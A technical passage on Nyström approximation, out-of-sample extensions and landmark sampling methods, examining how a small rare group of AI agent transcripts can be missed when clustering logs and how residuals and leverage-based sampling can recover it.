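An analyst could draw many samples and analyse each one. On average, it takes about 23 samples of 10% to get one with at least five members of the group. Mishne and Cohen (2013), in *Multiscale Anomaly Detection Using Diffusion Maps*, considered this approach for finding sea mines in sonar images, but objected that nobody knows in advance how many samples are enough. In one of their images, only about one random sample in five revealed the mine.

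### The missing group in the similarity matrix

The Nyström method computes the similarities between the landmarks and all items, and estimates the remaining similarities from those. *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method* (Musco and Musco, 2017) derives the method as a projection, which makes it easy to see what happens to an unsampled group.

Picture each item i as an arrow φᵢ in a space with many dimensions, chosen so that the similarity of two items is the dot product of their arrows. For cosine similarity, the arrow is just the item's embedding scaled to length 1. For the similarity exp(−distance²/2σ²), suitable arrows also exist, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. (They may not exist for a graph that keeps only each item's nearest neighbours, so the derivation doesn't cover every graph.) The derivation has four steps:

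1. Write the arrows as the rows of a matrix Φ. The full similarity matrix is then K = ΦΦᵀ. Call the landmark rows Φ_S.
2. Form the projection onto everything that combinations of landmarks can reach: P = Φ_Sᵀ(Φ_SΦ_Sᵀ)⁺Φ_S. The sign ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists. P leaves landmarks unchanged and replaces any other arrow with the closest combination of landmarks.
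3. Take dot products of the projected arrows: K̃ = (ΦP)(ΦP)ᵀ. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so this simplifies to ΦPΦᵀ.
4. Substitute P to get

K̃ = K_XS K_SS⁺ K_SX

K_XS holds the similarities between all items X and the landmarks S, K_SX is its transpose, and K_SS holds the similarities among the landmarks. With 300,000 actions and 1,000 landmarks, this method requires 300 million similarities instead of the 45 billion needed to compare every pair of actions.

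Now suppose all landmarks are ordinary. For simplicity, let any two ordinary items have similarity 1, any two of the 20 rare items have similarity 1, and any ordinary and rare item have similarity 0.01. The landmarks' arrows then all point the same way, and the rare items' arrows are almost at right angles to them. Projecting a rare item's arrow onto the landmarks' direction leaves an arrow of length 0.01. The dot product of two such arrows is 0.01 × 0.01, so the approximation gives two rare items a similarity of 0.0001 instead of the true value of 1. Adding more ordinary landmarks does not change this.

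The usual measure of accuracy would barely show this error. K̃ is exactly right for every pair that includes an ordinary item, and wrong only in a block of 20 by 20 entries. The square root of the sum of squared entries is about 20 for the error and about 9,980 for the full matrix. So the approximation is accurate to 0.2%, even though it has erased the group. Musco and Musco similarly warn that uniform sampling can miss small but important clusters when one cluster is much larger than the rest.

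### Coordinates for the items left out

Spectral clustering also needs coordinates for the items that aren't landmarks. An eigenvector ψ of the landmark graph gives each landmark one coordinate. Let w(xⱼ, xᵢ) be the probability that a random walk at landmark xⱼ steps to landmark xᵢ, which is their similarity divided by the total similarity of xⱼ to all landmarks. For an eigenvector of these step probabilities,

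Σᵢ w(xⱼ, xᵢ) ψ(xᵢ) = λ ψ(xⱼ)

Dividing by λ expresses each landmark's coordinate through the coordinates of all landmarks. The right-hand side of the result uses only similarities to landmarks, and anyone can compute those for an item x outside the sample too. This gives the extension formula:

ψ(x) = (1/λ) Σᵢ w(x, xᵢ) ψ(xᵢ)

Bengio, Paiement and colleagues showed in *Out-of-Sample Extensions for LLE, Isomap, MDS, Eigenmaps, and Spectral Clustering* that one formula of this type covers five popular methods.

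The weights w(x, xᵢ) add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of landmark coordinates. If all the landmarks are ordinary, a rare item gets an average of ordinary coordinates, which puts it inside the background. The factor 1/λ, where λ is 1 minus the Laplacian eigenvalue, stretches the coordinates slightly, by about 3% at most for the four background eigenvectors in the earlier example of a long, thin cloud.

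In the worked example with 1,000 landmarks, a rare item has a similarity of 0.01 to each landmark, for a total of 10. Dividing each similarity by the total gives weights of 0.01/10 = 0.001. An ordinary item has a similarity of 1 to each landmark and a total of 1,000, so its weights are also 0.001. The rare item gets the same coordinates as an ordinary one because the division removes the only sign that it was far from the landmarks.

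Real landmarks are more spread out than that. If a rare item is equally dissimilar to all of them, it gets the plain average of their coordinates. When the landmarks have equal degrees, that average is zero for every eigenvector after the first, so the item lands in the centre of the map. More often, some landmarks are closer than others. If the nearest is 3σ away and the next 4σ, and similarity falls as exp(−distance²/2σ²), the nearest gets 97% of the weight. At 6σ and 7σ, it gets 99.8%. So the further this group lies from the landmarks, the closer the formula places it to its nearest landmark, which is a single ordinary transcript.

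The 20 do stay close to each other, since similar items get similar weights. A density-based algorithm might detect an unusually dense spot there, but it would have to find that spot among ordinary transcripts, and unrelated oddities can land in the same place.

The version that Bengio and colleagues give for spectral clustering instead divides each similarity by the square root of both items' totals, so a rare item in the worked example keeps a tenth of the normal coordinate length and is still recognisable. However, the Ng, Jordan and Weiss recipe then rescales every row to length 1, which removes this difference in length too.

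Bengio and colleagues tested their extension formula on 698 synthetic images of faces. They left out one image, computed its coordinates with the formula, and compared them with the coordinates it had when it was in the training data. The error was about as large as the change caused by replacing 1% to 4% of the training images. That is a good result for an ordinary new item, but leaving out one item is very different from leaving out a whole group, because a transcript left out on its own still has the other 19 members of its group among the landmarks. Even if all 20 members got badly wrong coordinates, the average error over 10,000 items would barely change.

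### Interpolation and extrapolation

Mishne and Cohen conclude more generally that all the popular extension methods interpolate, because they compute a new item's coordinates as a weighted sum of values at the sampled items, with weights that depend on distance. If the sample consists of a single background cluster, its eigenvectors describe only variation within that cluster. Separating an unsampled anomaly would require extrapolation, and Mishne and Cohen say it is unclear how to do that on the learned map, "if at all possible".

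In the long-cloud example, every axis of the map measures position along the cloud, from reading code to running tests, so a silent search failure could not have an unusual value on any axis. Adding more eigenvectors of the same sample only adds finer waves along the cloud.

*PCA-Based Out-of-Sample Extension for Dimensionality Reduction* (Aizenbud, Bermanis and Averbuch, 2015) gives a partial counterexample. It used a diffusion map to reduce network activity records from the US defence research agency DARPA from 14 measurements each to five coordinates. When the map was extended to a new day of data with the Nyström formula, a known anomaly landed visibly outside the horseshoe-shaped curve of normal records. But the 1,321 training records already included several labelled attacks. Mishne and Cohen's argument is about anomalies that the sample doesn't represent at all, so this result doesn't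 contradict it. The result also suggests that a sample with a few related failures could be enough to place a new one sensibly.

### How far different extensions reach

The formula above divides by λ, so it greatly magnifies small errors for eigenvectors with a very small λ. To limit this, Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Geometric harmonics*, write a function on the landmarks, such as one coordinate of a diffusion map, as a sum of eigenvectors of a similarity matrix. They drop every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is less than a fraction δ of the largest, and extend only the others. Errors can then grow by a factor of at most 1/δ, which is 100 when δ = 0.01.

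They also show that the distance a function can sensibly extend from the data is inversely proportional to how fast it oscillates over the sample. If the slowest wave extends four units beyond the data, a wave with four times as many oscillations extends only one. Beyond that distance the extension fades to zero, which again puts a distant item in the middle of a map centred on zero.

This also matters if one of the 20 transcripts is a landmark. An eigenvector that is large on only one transcript drops to nearly zero over a short distance, so it has a short reach. The other 19 get a similar coordinate only if they are very close to the landmark. A loose group could therefore split, with some members next to the landmark and others in the background.

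A Laplacian pyramid avoids having to choose a single reach. It handles each coordinate separately:

1. Estimate the coordinate at every landmark by a smooth average over the others, using a very wide similarity function.
2. Subtract the estimates from the true values.
3. Estimate the remaining differences in the same way with a narrower function, and repeat until they are small.
4. For a new item, compute the corresponding average at every level and add them up.

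Smooth coordinates need only a few levels, and rapidly changing ones need more. This helps with new items in well-sampled regions, but a distant group gains little, because each level still averages values from ordinary landmarks, and the narrow levels rely almost entirely on the nearest landmark. Mishne and Cohen used Laplacian pyramids and still found that their results depended on which pixels they had sampled.

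In *Landmark Diffusion Maps (L-dMaps)*, Long and Ferguson require every item to have a landmark within the width of the similarity function (σ here), although they say a distance of a few σ may be enough in practice. They describe the extension as accurate within this distance and poor beyond it.

Their map also gives each landmark a weight equal to the number of items for which it is the nearest landmark. If a landmark represents the 20 rare transcripts, it gets a weight of 20, and the group keeps its true share of the data. But if an analyst uses this weighting with a random sample that missed the group, each of the 20 adds to the weight of its nearest ordinary landmark, so they appear in the map as extra copies of ordinary transcripts.

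Long and Ferguson use the distances between all pairs of items to choose landmarks that satisfy their condition. An analyst who samples at random can instead use the condition as a check, by listing every item that has no landmark within σ. Long and Ferguson also require the landmarks to form a single connected graph. This is reasonable for the molecular simulations they study, but it rules out a completely isolated group.

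### The residual as a warning

Although an extension can't place an unsampled group correctly, the projection shows that something is missing. For any item x, the residual

K(x, x) − K̃(x, x) = ‖φₓ − Pφₓ‖²

is the squared length of the part of its arrow that the landmarks can't reproduce. Musco and Musco show that a projection never makes an arrow longer, so the residual can't be negative. In the worked example, it is 0 for an ordinary item and 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999 for a rare one. An analyst can therefore flag the 20 before trusting their coordinates.

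The test takes little extra computation because it reuses the similarities to the landmarks, which the extension needs anyway. It must use them before they are divided to make the weights add up to 1. Bengio and colleagues show that the extension formula gives the coordinates that best match a new item's similarities to the landmarks, and note that the fit leaves out the item's similarity to itself. The residual measures the mismatch in that self-similarity.

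Coifman and Lafon interpret the matrix K − K̃ statistically. If the similarities are covariances between random quantities, the matrix measures how much randomness remains in the unsampled quantities once the sampled ones are known. A residual near 1 then means the landmarks give almost no information about the item.

In a real log, ordinary transcripts also have residuals above zero, and how large they are depends on the width σ. Take an item for which only one landmark is close enough to matter:

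| Distance to that landmark | Similarity | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1σ | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2σ | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3σ | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

If ordinary transcripts are typically 2σ from their nearest landmark, they have residuals of 0.98, and a rare group at 0.9999 hardly stands out. The analyst needs a larger σ or more landmarks to cover the ordinary transcripts well. A fixed cutoff such as 0.9 makes little sense without first looking at the residuals of ordinary transcripts.

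Cosine similarity has the opposite problem. With embeddings of 3,072 numbers, such as those Zhong and colleagues use, 3,072 landmarks can be enough to span the entire space. Every arrow is then some combination of landmarks, so every residual is zero, including those of the missing group. The projection allows any combination, even one that adds and subtracts thousands of ordinary transcripts to produce one rare one.

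Using only the leading eigenvectors fixes this. With unit-length eigenvectors ψ₁ to ψₘ of K_SS, extended with the unnormalised similarities, and their eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ, the residual becomes

K(x, x) − (λ₁ψ₁(x)² + … + λₘψₘ(x)²)

Directions that hardly any landmarks share no longer count as explained.

This version also helps when the sample contains exactly one of the 20, which happens in about 27% of samples of 10%. In the worked example, that one landmark represents the other 19 exactly, so their plain residuals are all zero. But with 999 ordinary landmarks and one rare one, the two largest eigenvalues of K_SS are about 999 and 1, and in a real log many background eigenvectors could have eigenvalues between those two. If the map leaves out the rare group's eigenvector, the group has no axis on the map, and the plain residual is still zero. The residual computed from only the eigenvectors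 that the map uses is still about 0.9999.

### Extensions with a built-in warning

Some extension methods return a measure of abnormality along with the coordinates. They don't all measure the same thing, and some versions would miss the group in the worked example.

*Gaussian Process Regression for Out-of-Sample Extension* (Barkan, Weill and Averbuch, 2016) treats an item's unknown coordinate as a random quantity and gives each new item a degree of abnormality. It also shows that the Nyström extension is a special case of its method. In Gaussian process regression, the standard formula for the variance of a prediction is the residual above with a noise term added to K_SS. This term makes the variance depend on how many landmarks are similar to the item. In the worked example, with a noise variance of 0.1, 999 ordinary landmarks and one rare one, the variance is about 0.0001 for an ordinary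 item and 0.09 for a rare one. The 19 unsampled members of the rare group therefore still stand out, even though one member is a landmark.

The method of Aizenbud and colleagues uses only the landmarks within a set distance of the new item and treats each one's coordinates as a noisy estimate of the item's own. It takes a weighted average of these estimates, giving nearer landmarks more weight. In the refined version, the weights also reflect the local shape of the map. The abnormality score measures how widely the individual estimates spread around the average. The result on the DARPA data covers only one known anomaly, which scored 2.72 × 10⁻⁷, about 440 times the average of 6.21 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the other new records.

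A low score from this method is weak evidence that an item is ordinary. If the landmarks within the set distance of a rare transcript all occupy the same small part of the map, their estimates agree, and the score can be low even though the transcript is quite far from each of them. If no landmark is within that distance, the method has nothing to average, which is a useful warning. The proof that bounds the method's error assumes that every possible item has a landmark within a distance δ, and an unsampled group can break this assumption.

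Bermanis, Rotbart and colleagues (2018), in *Incomplete Pivoted QR-based Dimensionality Reduction*, let the user set a distortion limit μ. The algorithm adds landmarks until the projection removes a length of at most μ from every item in the training data. No distance between two training items then shrinks by more than 2μ. For a new item x with coordinates F(x), the algorithm computes

μ(x) = √(‖x‖² − ‖F(x)‖²)

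and calls the item abnormal if this exceeds the limit. This is the square root of the residual, computed directly on the data. In the worked example, a missing rare item would get a value of almost 1, and any sensible limit would flag it.

The limit should be well below the distance between the group and its surroundings. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart. At μ = 0.25, distances can shrink by up to 0.5, so the two could end up in the same place. Bermanis and colleagues accept this kind of loss within dense regions to preserve the larger gaps between clusters. That is a poor choice if the rare group is a small bump on the edge of a dense region.

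Their diffusion-map version can fail even for a distant group. It describes a new item by its probabilities of stepping to each training item, and the user has to define those probabilities. One of their suggestions is to divide each of the item's similarities by the total. In the worked example, this gives a rare item the same probabilities as an ordinary one, so its distortion is also the same and the algorithm classifies it as normal. An analyst who uses this version should therefore also check the raw similarities, for example each item's largest similarity to any landmark.

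Bermanis and colleagues also treat all training data as normal by definition. This makes sense if the training data come from a period without failures. But in an agent log, the failure may have been present from the start. If the training data include a member of the rare group, it counts as normal, and the distortion test will then accept the other members.

### A rare group or twenty one-offs

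A large residual means that the landmarks don't represent an item well, but it doesn't show whether other items resemble it. Suppose the test flags 200 transcripts, made up of the 20 that share the failure and 180 one-offs, such as a corrupted file, a run in an unexpected language or a summary that the language model got wrong. All 200 can have residuals of 0.99 or more, so ranking them by residual won't put the 20 together. An analyst who reads ten of them at random will find, on average, only one from the group, which isn't enough to show a pattern.

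The missing information is in the similarities between the flagged items, which the Nyström method never computes. K − K̃ is about 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999 for two members of the group, but close to zero for two unrelated one-offs, because K and K̃ are then both close to zero. The analyst can compute the similarities among 200 flagged transcripts with 19,900 comparisons, then cluster those 200 separately.

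The group is also much easier to separate among the flagged transcripts, where it makes up 10% of the total, compared with 0.2% of the log. As with peeling, having fewer items reduces the noise. At q = 0.05 in the block model, the noise falls from 21.8 to about 3, well below the group's signal of 9.

None of this helps if the group is close to the landmarks. A transcript with a similarity of 0.9 to an ordinary landmark has a residual of at most 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, whatever the agent did in it. If the summaries describe silent search failures in almost the same words as ordinary searches, the residuals will be small and the 20 transcripts won't be flagged.

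## Theory: sampling methods that keep small groups

An analyst can compute the residual only after choosing landmarks, so it can show that a group is missing but can't prevent the loss. Other methods are meant to prevent it by making unusual items more likely to become landmarks than they would be under uniform sampling.

### Ridge leverage scores

The ridge leverage score measures how poorly the other items can stand in for a given item. For a similarity matrix K and a number λ > 0 that the user chooses, item i has the score

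lᵢ = (K(K + λI)⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

which lies between 0 and 1. Musco and Musco give an equivalent definition that is easier to interpret. With φᵢ as the arrow for item i, the score is the smallest value that

(1/λ)‖φᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼφⱼ‖² + Σⱼ yⱼ²

can take for any choice of numbers yⱼ. The first term is the error from rebuilding the item as a combination of all items, itself included. The second is a penalty for putting most of the weight on a few of them. If an item has many near-copies, the combination can use a little of each, so the score is low. For a one-off, the combination has to rely on the item itself.

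The scores add up to the effective dimension, d_eff, which is roughly the number of dimensions needed to reproduce K to within an error of λ.

In an ideal log, items are identical within groups (similarity 1) and unrelated between groups (similarity 0). A group of m items contributes a single non-zero eigenvalue, m, to K. In K(K + λI)⁻¹ this eigenvalue becomes m/(m + λ), which is the group's total score, so each member scores 1/(m + λ).

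| λ | Total score of the 9,980 | Total score of the 20 | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 8% |

At λ = 5, group size hardly matters, and each rare transcript is about 400 times as likely as an ordinary one to become a landmark. At λ = 200, rare transcripts lose most of that advantage. So λ acts as a soft threshold on group size, with groups counting almost fully if they are much larger than λ and very little if they are much smaller.

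### Estimating the scores from a sample

Alaoui and Mahoney showed in 2015 that sampling by these scores gives strong guarantees, as *Faster Low-Rank Approximation and Kernel Ridge Regression via the Block-Nyström Method* (2025) recounts. But the formula needs the full similarity matrix, which the analyst was trying to avoid computing. Musco and Musco get around this with a recursive algorithm:

1. If few items remain (at most 192 log(1/δ), where δ controls the probability of failure), return all of them as landmarks.
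2. Otherwise, keep each item with probability ½.
3. Run the whole procedure on this half, with δ/3 in place of δ, to get a set of weighted landmarks.
4. Use those landmarks to estimate the score of every item at the current level, including the items that step 2 dropped. With S as the matrix that selects and weights the landmarks, the estimate is l̃ᵢ = (3/2λ)(K − KS(SᵀKS + λI)⁻¹SᵀK)ᵢᵢ.
5. Make item i a landmark with probability pᵢ = min(1, 16 l̃ᵢ log(Σ l̃/δ)), and give it the weight 1/√pᵢ.

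With 10,000 transcripts and δ = 0.01, the algorithm halves the log three times, leaving about 1,250. On average 2.5 of the 20 remain, and there is a 7% chance that none do.

Suppose the algorithm returns to the level with 2,500 transcripts and no landmark is similar to the group's members there. In the ideal log, each member's estimated score is then 3/(2λ), or 0.3 at λ = 5. Multiplying this score by 16 log(Σ l̃/δ) gives a value far above 1, so step 5 keeps every group member at that level.

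More generally, if the landmarks represent j members of the group, the estimate is 1.5/(j + λ). At the top level j is about 10, so the estimate is about 0.1, while the true score is 0.04. Having fewer members of a group represented therefore raises its members' estimated scores. Without weights, the algorithm would treat ordinary behaviour as much rarer than it is, because a few hundred landmarks stand for about 5,000 ordinary transcripts. In this example the algorithm keeps about 320 landmarks, including all 20 rare transcripts.

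The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, every unit-length vector x satisfies

xᵀKx − λ ≤ xᵀK̃x ≤ xᵀKx

where K̃ is the Nyström approximation. Take x spread evenly over the 20. Then xᵀKx is 20 in the ideal log, but xᵀK̃x would be 0 if the landmarks missed the group. The guarantee rules this out at λ = 5 and allows it at λ = 200. If the members have an average similarity of only 0.5 to each other, xᵀKx falls to 10.5, and λ has to be below that.

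The algorithm returns at most 384 d_eff log(d_eff/δ) landmarks. For the example, this bound is about 3,600, so it is loose. With s landmarks, the algorithm computes on the order of ns similarities, and its running time grows as ns².

Musco and Musco also have a version in which the user sets the number of landmarks and the algorithm picks λ. It sets λ to the sum of all eigenvalues after the first k, divided by k, where k is somewhat smaller than the number of landmarks. Suppose k is 100, the eigenvalues add up to 10,000, and the first 100 account for 80% of that. Then λ is 2,000/100 = 20, and the user may never notice that the guarantee no longer covers a group of 20, because the algorithm chose λ.

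In the paper's tests on Covertype, a dataset of 581,012 forest records, the algorithm needed 650 landmarks to reach the accuracy that uniform sampling reached with 3,800. On a dataset of songs with fairly even scores, it only narrowly beat uniform sampling. The better approximations also made little difference to classification and regression results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Other ways to choose landmarks

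In the table, k is the number of landmarks and n is the number of items. The multiples of kn for the last three methods come from tests in *Randomly pivoted Cholesky* (Chen, Epperly and colleagues, 2022). They include the similarities needed for the Nyström approximation itself. Uniform sampling needs kn similarities for that step.

| Method | Rule | Cost | Must it examine every item? |
|---|---|---|---|
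| Uniform | Same chance for every item | Almost none to choose | No |
| Metadata strata | Draw a set number per model, task or tool | Almost none to choose | Only its metadata |
| k-means landmarks | Cluster the items and use the centres | About kn distances per pass | Yes |
| Farthest-point | Take the item farthest from the current landmarks | About kn distances | Yes |
| Inverse density | Chance falls with the number of items nearby | Up to n² distances, fewer with boxes | Yes |
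| Recursive ridge leverage | Chance rises with the estimated score | About 3kn similarities | Yes |
| Randomly pivoted Cholesky | Chance proportional to the current residual | (k + 1)n similarities | Yes |
| Determinantal | Chance of a whole set proportional to its determinant | 80kn to 200kn similarities | Yes |

A method that examines only a tenth of the log can't favour a group it hasn't sampled, so it has the same 12% chance of missing all 20 items in a small group as a uniform 10% sample. Methods that examine every item need an embedding for each one, so they save time on the eigenvectors, but the language model still has to summarise the whole log. Stratifying by metadata avoids summarising the whole log.

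Randomly pivoted Cholesky starts with no landmarks, so each item's residual is its similarity to itself. It picks an item at random, with probability proportional to its residual, and makes it a landmark. It then subtracts the part of each residual that the new landmark explains, and repeats. In the ideal log, the first pick is almost certainly ordinary. That pick reduces the residuals of all 9,980 ordinary transcripts to zero, so the second pick must be one of the 20 rare transcripts.

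Determinantal sampling is more likely to choose a set of landmarks if their similarity matrix has a larger determinant. The determinant is zero if two landmarks are identical and largest if they are all unrelated, so the method favours varied sets. It has the tightest error guarantees, but Chen and colleagues found that a standard program for it often failed to return any sample when the similarity matrix had many near-duplicates. Going by the table, choosing 1,000 landmarks from 300,000 actions would mean computing 24 to 60 billion similarities, about as many as comparing every pair.

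Several other methods are similar to farthest-point sampling. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) uses k-means++ seeding, which picks items at random with probability proportional to their squared distance from the nearest landmark. *Spectral Clustering using Eigenspectrum Shape Based Nyström Sampling* (Bouneffouf, 2020) describes a rule that needs less computation because each step considers only a new random subset and picks the item in it that is least similar to the landmarks chosen so far. If each subset is 1% of the log, it has an 18% chance of containing at least one of the 20, but over 50 steps at least one subset will almost certainly contain one.

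Inverse-density sampling is common in cell biology, where rare cell types pose a similar problem. *ICARUS v3, a massively scalable web server for single-cell RNA-seq analysis* describes one such method, geometric sketching, which covers the data with boxes of equal volume and draws cells from the boxes, so a crowded box counts no more than a sparse one. Sampling this way can also help with common cell types. According to *Benchmarking sketching methods on spatial transcriptomics data*, clustering tends to split over-sampled cell types into several near-identical clusters and merge under-sampled ones.

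Stratifying by metadata helps when the failure is concentrated in a small stratum. If all 20 failing transcripts used a tool that appears in only 100 runs, drawing 20 transcripts for each of ten tools finds four of the failing ones on average, while a uniform sample of 200 finds 0.4. If the failure is spread evenly over all tools, stratifying gives no advantage. *Sphetcher* (Do, Elbassioni and Canzar, 2020) combines the two ideas by covering the data with spheres and letting the user add fairness requirements based on prior knowledge.

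### Which method to prefer

The survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) recommends against ridge leverage sampling for general-purpose Nyström approximation, because the available algorithms require more computation than the Cholesky methods and in some examples are much less accurate for the same number of similarities. It recommends an accelerated version of randomly pivoted Cholesky, which draws landmarks from the same distribution as the standard version and can run over ten times faster.

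One of Chen and colleagues' tests resembles the problem of the 20 transcripts. They drew a smiling face with 10,000 points, of which 100 formed the eyes, and chose 40 landmarks. Uniform sampling missed both eyes 99.6% of the time and ridge leverage sampling missed them 95% of the time, while randomly pivoted Cholesky avoided this failure. The comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages, because the 99.6% doesn't fit the stated sizes: 40 uniform draws should miss all 100 eye points only about 67% of the time.

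In their test on molecules, a good overall average hid large errors on a small group. With landmarks chosen from about 100,000 training molecules, uniform sampling predicted an energy level slightly more accurately than the other methods across the whole test set. On the nine largest molecules, however, its average error was 0.507, compared with 0.030 for randomly pivoted Cholesky.

For rare groups, Musco and Musco's method has a more relevant theoretical guarantee than randomly pivoted Cholesky, even if the latter does better in practice. A 2026 theorem on randomly pivoted Cholesky, obtained by the AI model GPT 5.6, bounds only the total residual over all items. With r/ε + O(r√(log r) + r log(1/ε)) landmarks, the expected total is within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible with r dimensions. If the best possible total is 2,000 and ε is 0.1, the theorem allows an extra 200. Missing the 20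 rare items adds at most 20, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Musco and Musco's guarantee covers every direction separately, so with a small enough λ it protects even a group that adds little to the total.

Neither guarantee ensures that spectral clustering on the approximate matrix will find the group. Tremblay and Loukas concluded in their review that the most scalable sampling methods for spectral clustering have little theoretical support, and that methods with guarantees for the final clusters need strong assumptions or save little time.

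### Groups that are less distinct

Identical ordinary transcripts make these methods look better than they are. If each rare transcript has a similarity of 0.9 to the ordinary ones, the group's total score at λ = 5 falls from 0.80 to 0.43.

Variation among ordinary transcripts is a bigger problem. Suppose two transcripts in the same group have a similarity of 0.9, because a tenth of each arrow's squared length is unique to that transcript. At λ = 5, each of the 9,980 ordinary transcripts then adds about 0.02 to the total score, which comes to about 196. The rare group's share of the score drops from 44% to 0.6%, only three times its share of the log. Randomly pivoted Cholesky does better. Once it has picked several ordinary landmarks, the residuals are about 0.1 for each ordinary transcript and 1 for each rare one, so the chance that the next pick is rare is 20/(998 + 20), or 2%.

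Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, studied this for robot logs, where routine steps vastly outnumber rare ones. They drew half of each sample uniformly and half by a leverage score without a ridge. In a simulation where the rare group made up 0.2% of the log, like the 20 transcripts, its share rose as follows:

| Distance between the groups, in standard deviations | Increase in the rare group's share | Share of the sample |
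|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9 times | 2.6% |
| 10 | 42.8 times | 8.6% |
| 20 | 111 times | 22% |

For a distance of Δ standard deviations, the increase can't exceed 1 + Δ²/2, however rare the group is, so being rare doesn't get a group into the sample unless it is also far from everything else.

These figures assume that the score uses only the direction in which the groups differ. In another of their examples, the data varied in 20 directions, and the rare group differed only in the eighth most variable one. A score based on the top seven gave no increase. Using all 20 gave a 2.6-fold increase and the best ridge gave 2.9-fold, compared with 32.8-fold for the eighth direction alone. Methods that first reduce the embeddings to their most variable directions can therefore lose the rare group before sampling starts.

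They address this by scoring the data columns with the heaviest tails, since a small, distant group adds extreme values to a column. This worked when one column separated the rare group. It may work poorly on text embeddings, where a single behaviour rarely has its own coordinate.

In a robot-arm test, the arm had to push an object around an obstacle in 35 of 985 episodes. No single column was enough to identify these episodes, because they differed from the rest in where the goal lay relative to the object. Scoring single steps raised their share of the training data from 7% to at most 13%, while scoring windows of 24 steps, described relative to the goal, raised it to 22%. Agent actions that go beyond the scope set by the user are hard to find for the same reason.

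### One-offs can use up the budget

The main objection to sampling unusual items is that most of them may be noise. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts consist of 500 one-offs, the 20 in the rare group and 9,480 ordinary ones. In the ideal log each one-off has a score of 1/(1 + λ), which is 1/6 at λ = 5. The one-offs then have a total score of about 83, compared with 0.8 for the rare group. If an analyst draws 50 landmarks in proportion to the scores, about 49 are one-offs.

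The next table gives the chance that 50 landmarks include at least one of the 20. Without the one-offs, inverse-density sampling, ridge leverage sampling and randomly pivoted Cholesky would all almost certainly include one.

| Method | Chance of including the group |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% |
| Inverse density | 10% |
| Ridge leverage, λ = 5 | 38% |
| Determinantal | 68% |
| k-means++ seeding | 87% |
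| Randomly pivoted Cholesky | 87% |

Inverse-density sampling is no better than a uniform draw here, because it gives the whole rare group the same chance as a single one-off log. Randomly pivoted Cholesky does well because the residuals of the group's 20 members add up until one of them is chosen as a landmark. On average, it picks about 24 one-off logs before it picks a member of the group.

Farthest-point sampling isn't in the table because its result depends on small differences in distance. If the one-offs lie slightly farther out than the group, it selects all 500 of them before any member of the group. Greedy Cholesky, which always takes the point with the largest residual, similarly concentrated on outliers in one of Chen and colleagues' tests. Spectral clustering has a related problem. Tremblay and Loukas note that the simplest way to cut a graph, minimising the total weight of the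 cut links, often separates a single node from the rest.

k-means at its optimum would handle this log well, since giving the 20 their own centre reduces the total squared distance about 20 times as much as giving one to a one-off. But this holds only because the ordinary transcripts are identical. Once they vary, splitting them can reduce the total more.

With the 500 one-offs, raising λ from 5 to about 100 increases the rare group's share of the total score from 0.9% to about 2.7%, and raising λ further lowers it. At λ = 100, however, Musco and Musco's guarantee no longer covers a group of 20. At λ = 5, their algorithm still keeps all 20, but it needs about 980 landmarks instead of 320, and more than half of the 980 are one-offs.

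Another option is to sample only from items that have at least five neighbours within a chosen distance. In the ideal log, this removes every one-off and brings the rare group's share back to 44%. The analyst has to count neighbours in the full log, because a 10% sample contains two members of the group on average, which would leave each with only one neighbour. Like HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size, the rule removes groups that are too small, in this case those with five or fewer members. It can also remove a loose group if the distance is too short.

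A second round of sampling avoids setting this threshold in advance. The analyst first picks unusual items as landmarks, then looks for the closest matches to each one in the full log. This takes little extra computation, because the Nyström method has already computed each landmark's similarity to every item. A landmark from the rare group has 19 close matches, while a one-off has none. The second round matters most for randomly pivoted Cholesky. In the ideal log, that method never picks a second member of the group, so the landmarks alone don't show whether the member it picked is a one-off.

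The second round can't help if the first round picked none of the 20. It also works poorly if the members resemble ordinary transcripts as much as they resemble each other, because most of the closest matches are then ordinary. Identical retries within one transcript can mislead both checks, so the analyst should count how many transcripts the matches come from.

### Why rates need reweighting

A sample that favours rare groups gives wrong rates unless the analyst corrects for the oversampling. In the ideal log without one-offs, Musco and Musco's algorithm returned about 300 ordinary transcripts and all 20 rare ones. A simple count of that sample would give a failure rate of 6%, when the true rate is 0.2%.

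The usual correction weights each item by one over its probability of entering the sample. The rare transcripts entered with probability 1, so each counts once. The ordinary ones entered with probability about 0.03, so each counts about 33.5 times. The weighted total is close to 10,000, and the estimated rate is again 0.2%.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. If one of the 300 ordinary-looking transcripts also contains the failure, the estimated number of failures rises from 20 to more than 50.

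Some methods don't provide each item's probability of being sampled. Farthest-point sampling makes no random choices after its first landmark, except to break ties, which can leave many items with no chance of being chosen. In randomly pivoted Cholesky, each item's chance depends on all earlier picks. An analyst could instead weight each landmark by the number of items closest to it, as Long and Ferguson do, but this assumes that all of those items behave like the landmark. A safer option is to use the first sample to find the behaviour, then check for it in a separate uniform sample. If the behaviour occurs in 0.2% of transcripts, the uniform sample needs about 5,000 transcripts to contain ten cases, so this is practical only if a scanner can check them.

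*Distribution-based Sketching of Single-Cell Samples* (Oliva, 2022) criticises existing methods for either under-sampling rare cells or distorting the true frequencies, and proposes a method that preserves the frequencies. Unless the sampled items are weighted, preserving the frequencies conflicts with keeping a group this small, because a small sample with the true frequencies would usually contain none of the group.

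The correction for sampling probabilities belongs in the estimate of the rate, and applying it when fitting the map may do harm. Saxena and Scheinker found that fully correcting during training cancelled the benefit of their method, and the results matched those of uniform sampling. The same could happen with clustering. The rare group makes up 6% of the 320 unweighted landmarks, which makes it easier to separate, but weighting the landmarks to match the full log would return its share to 0.2%.

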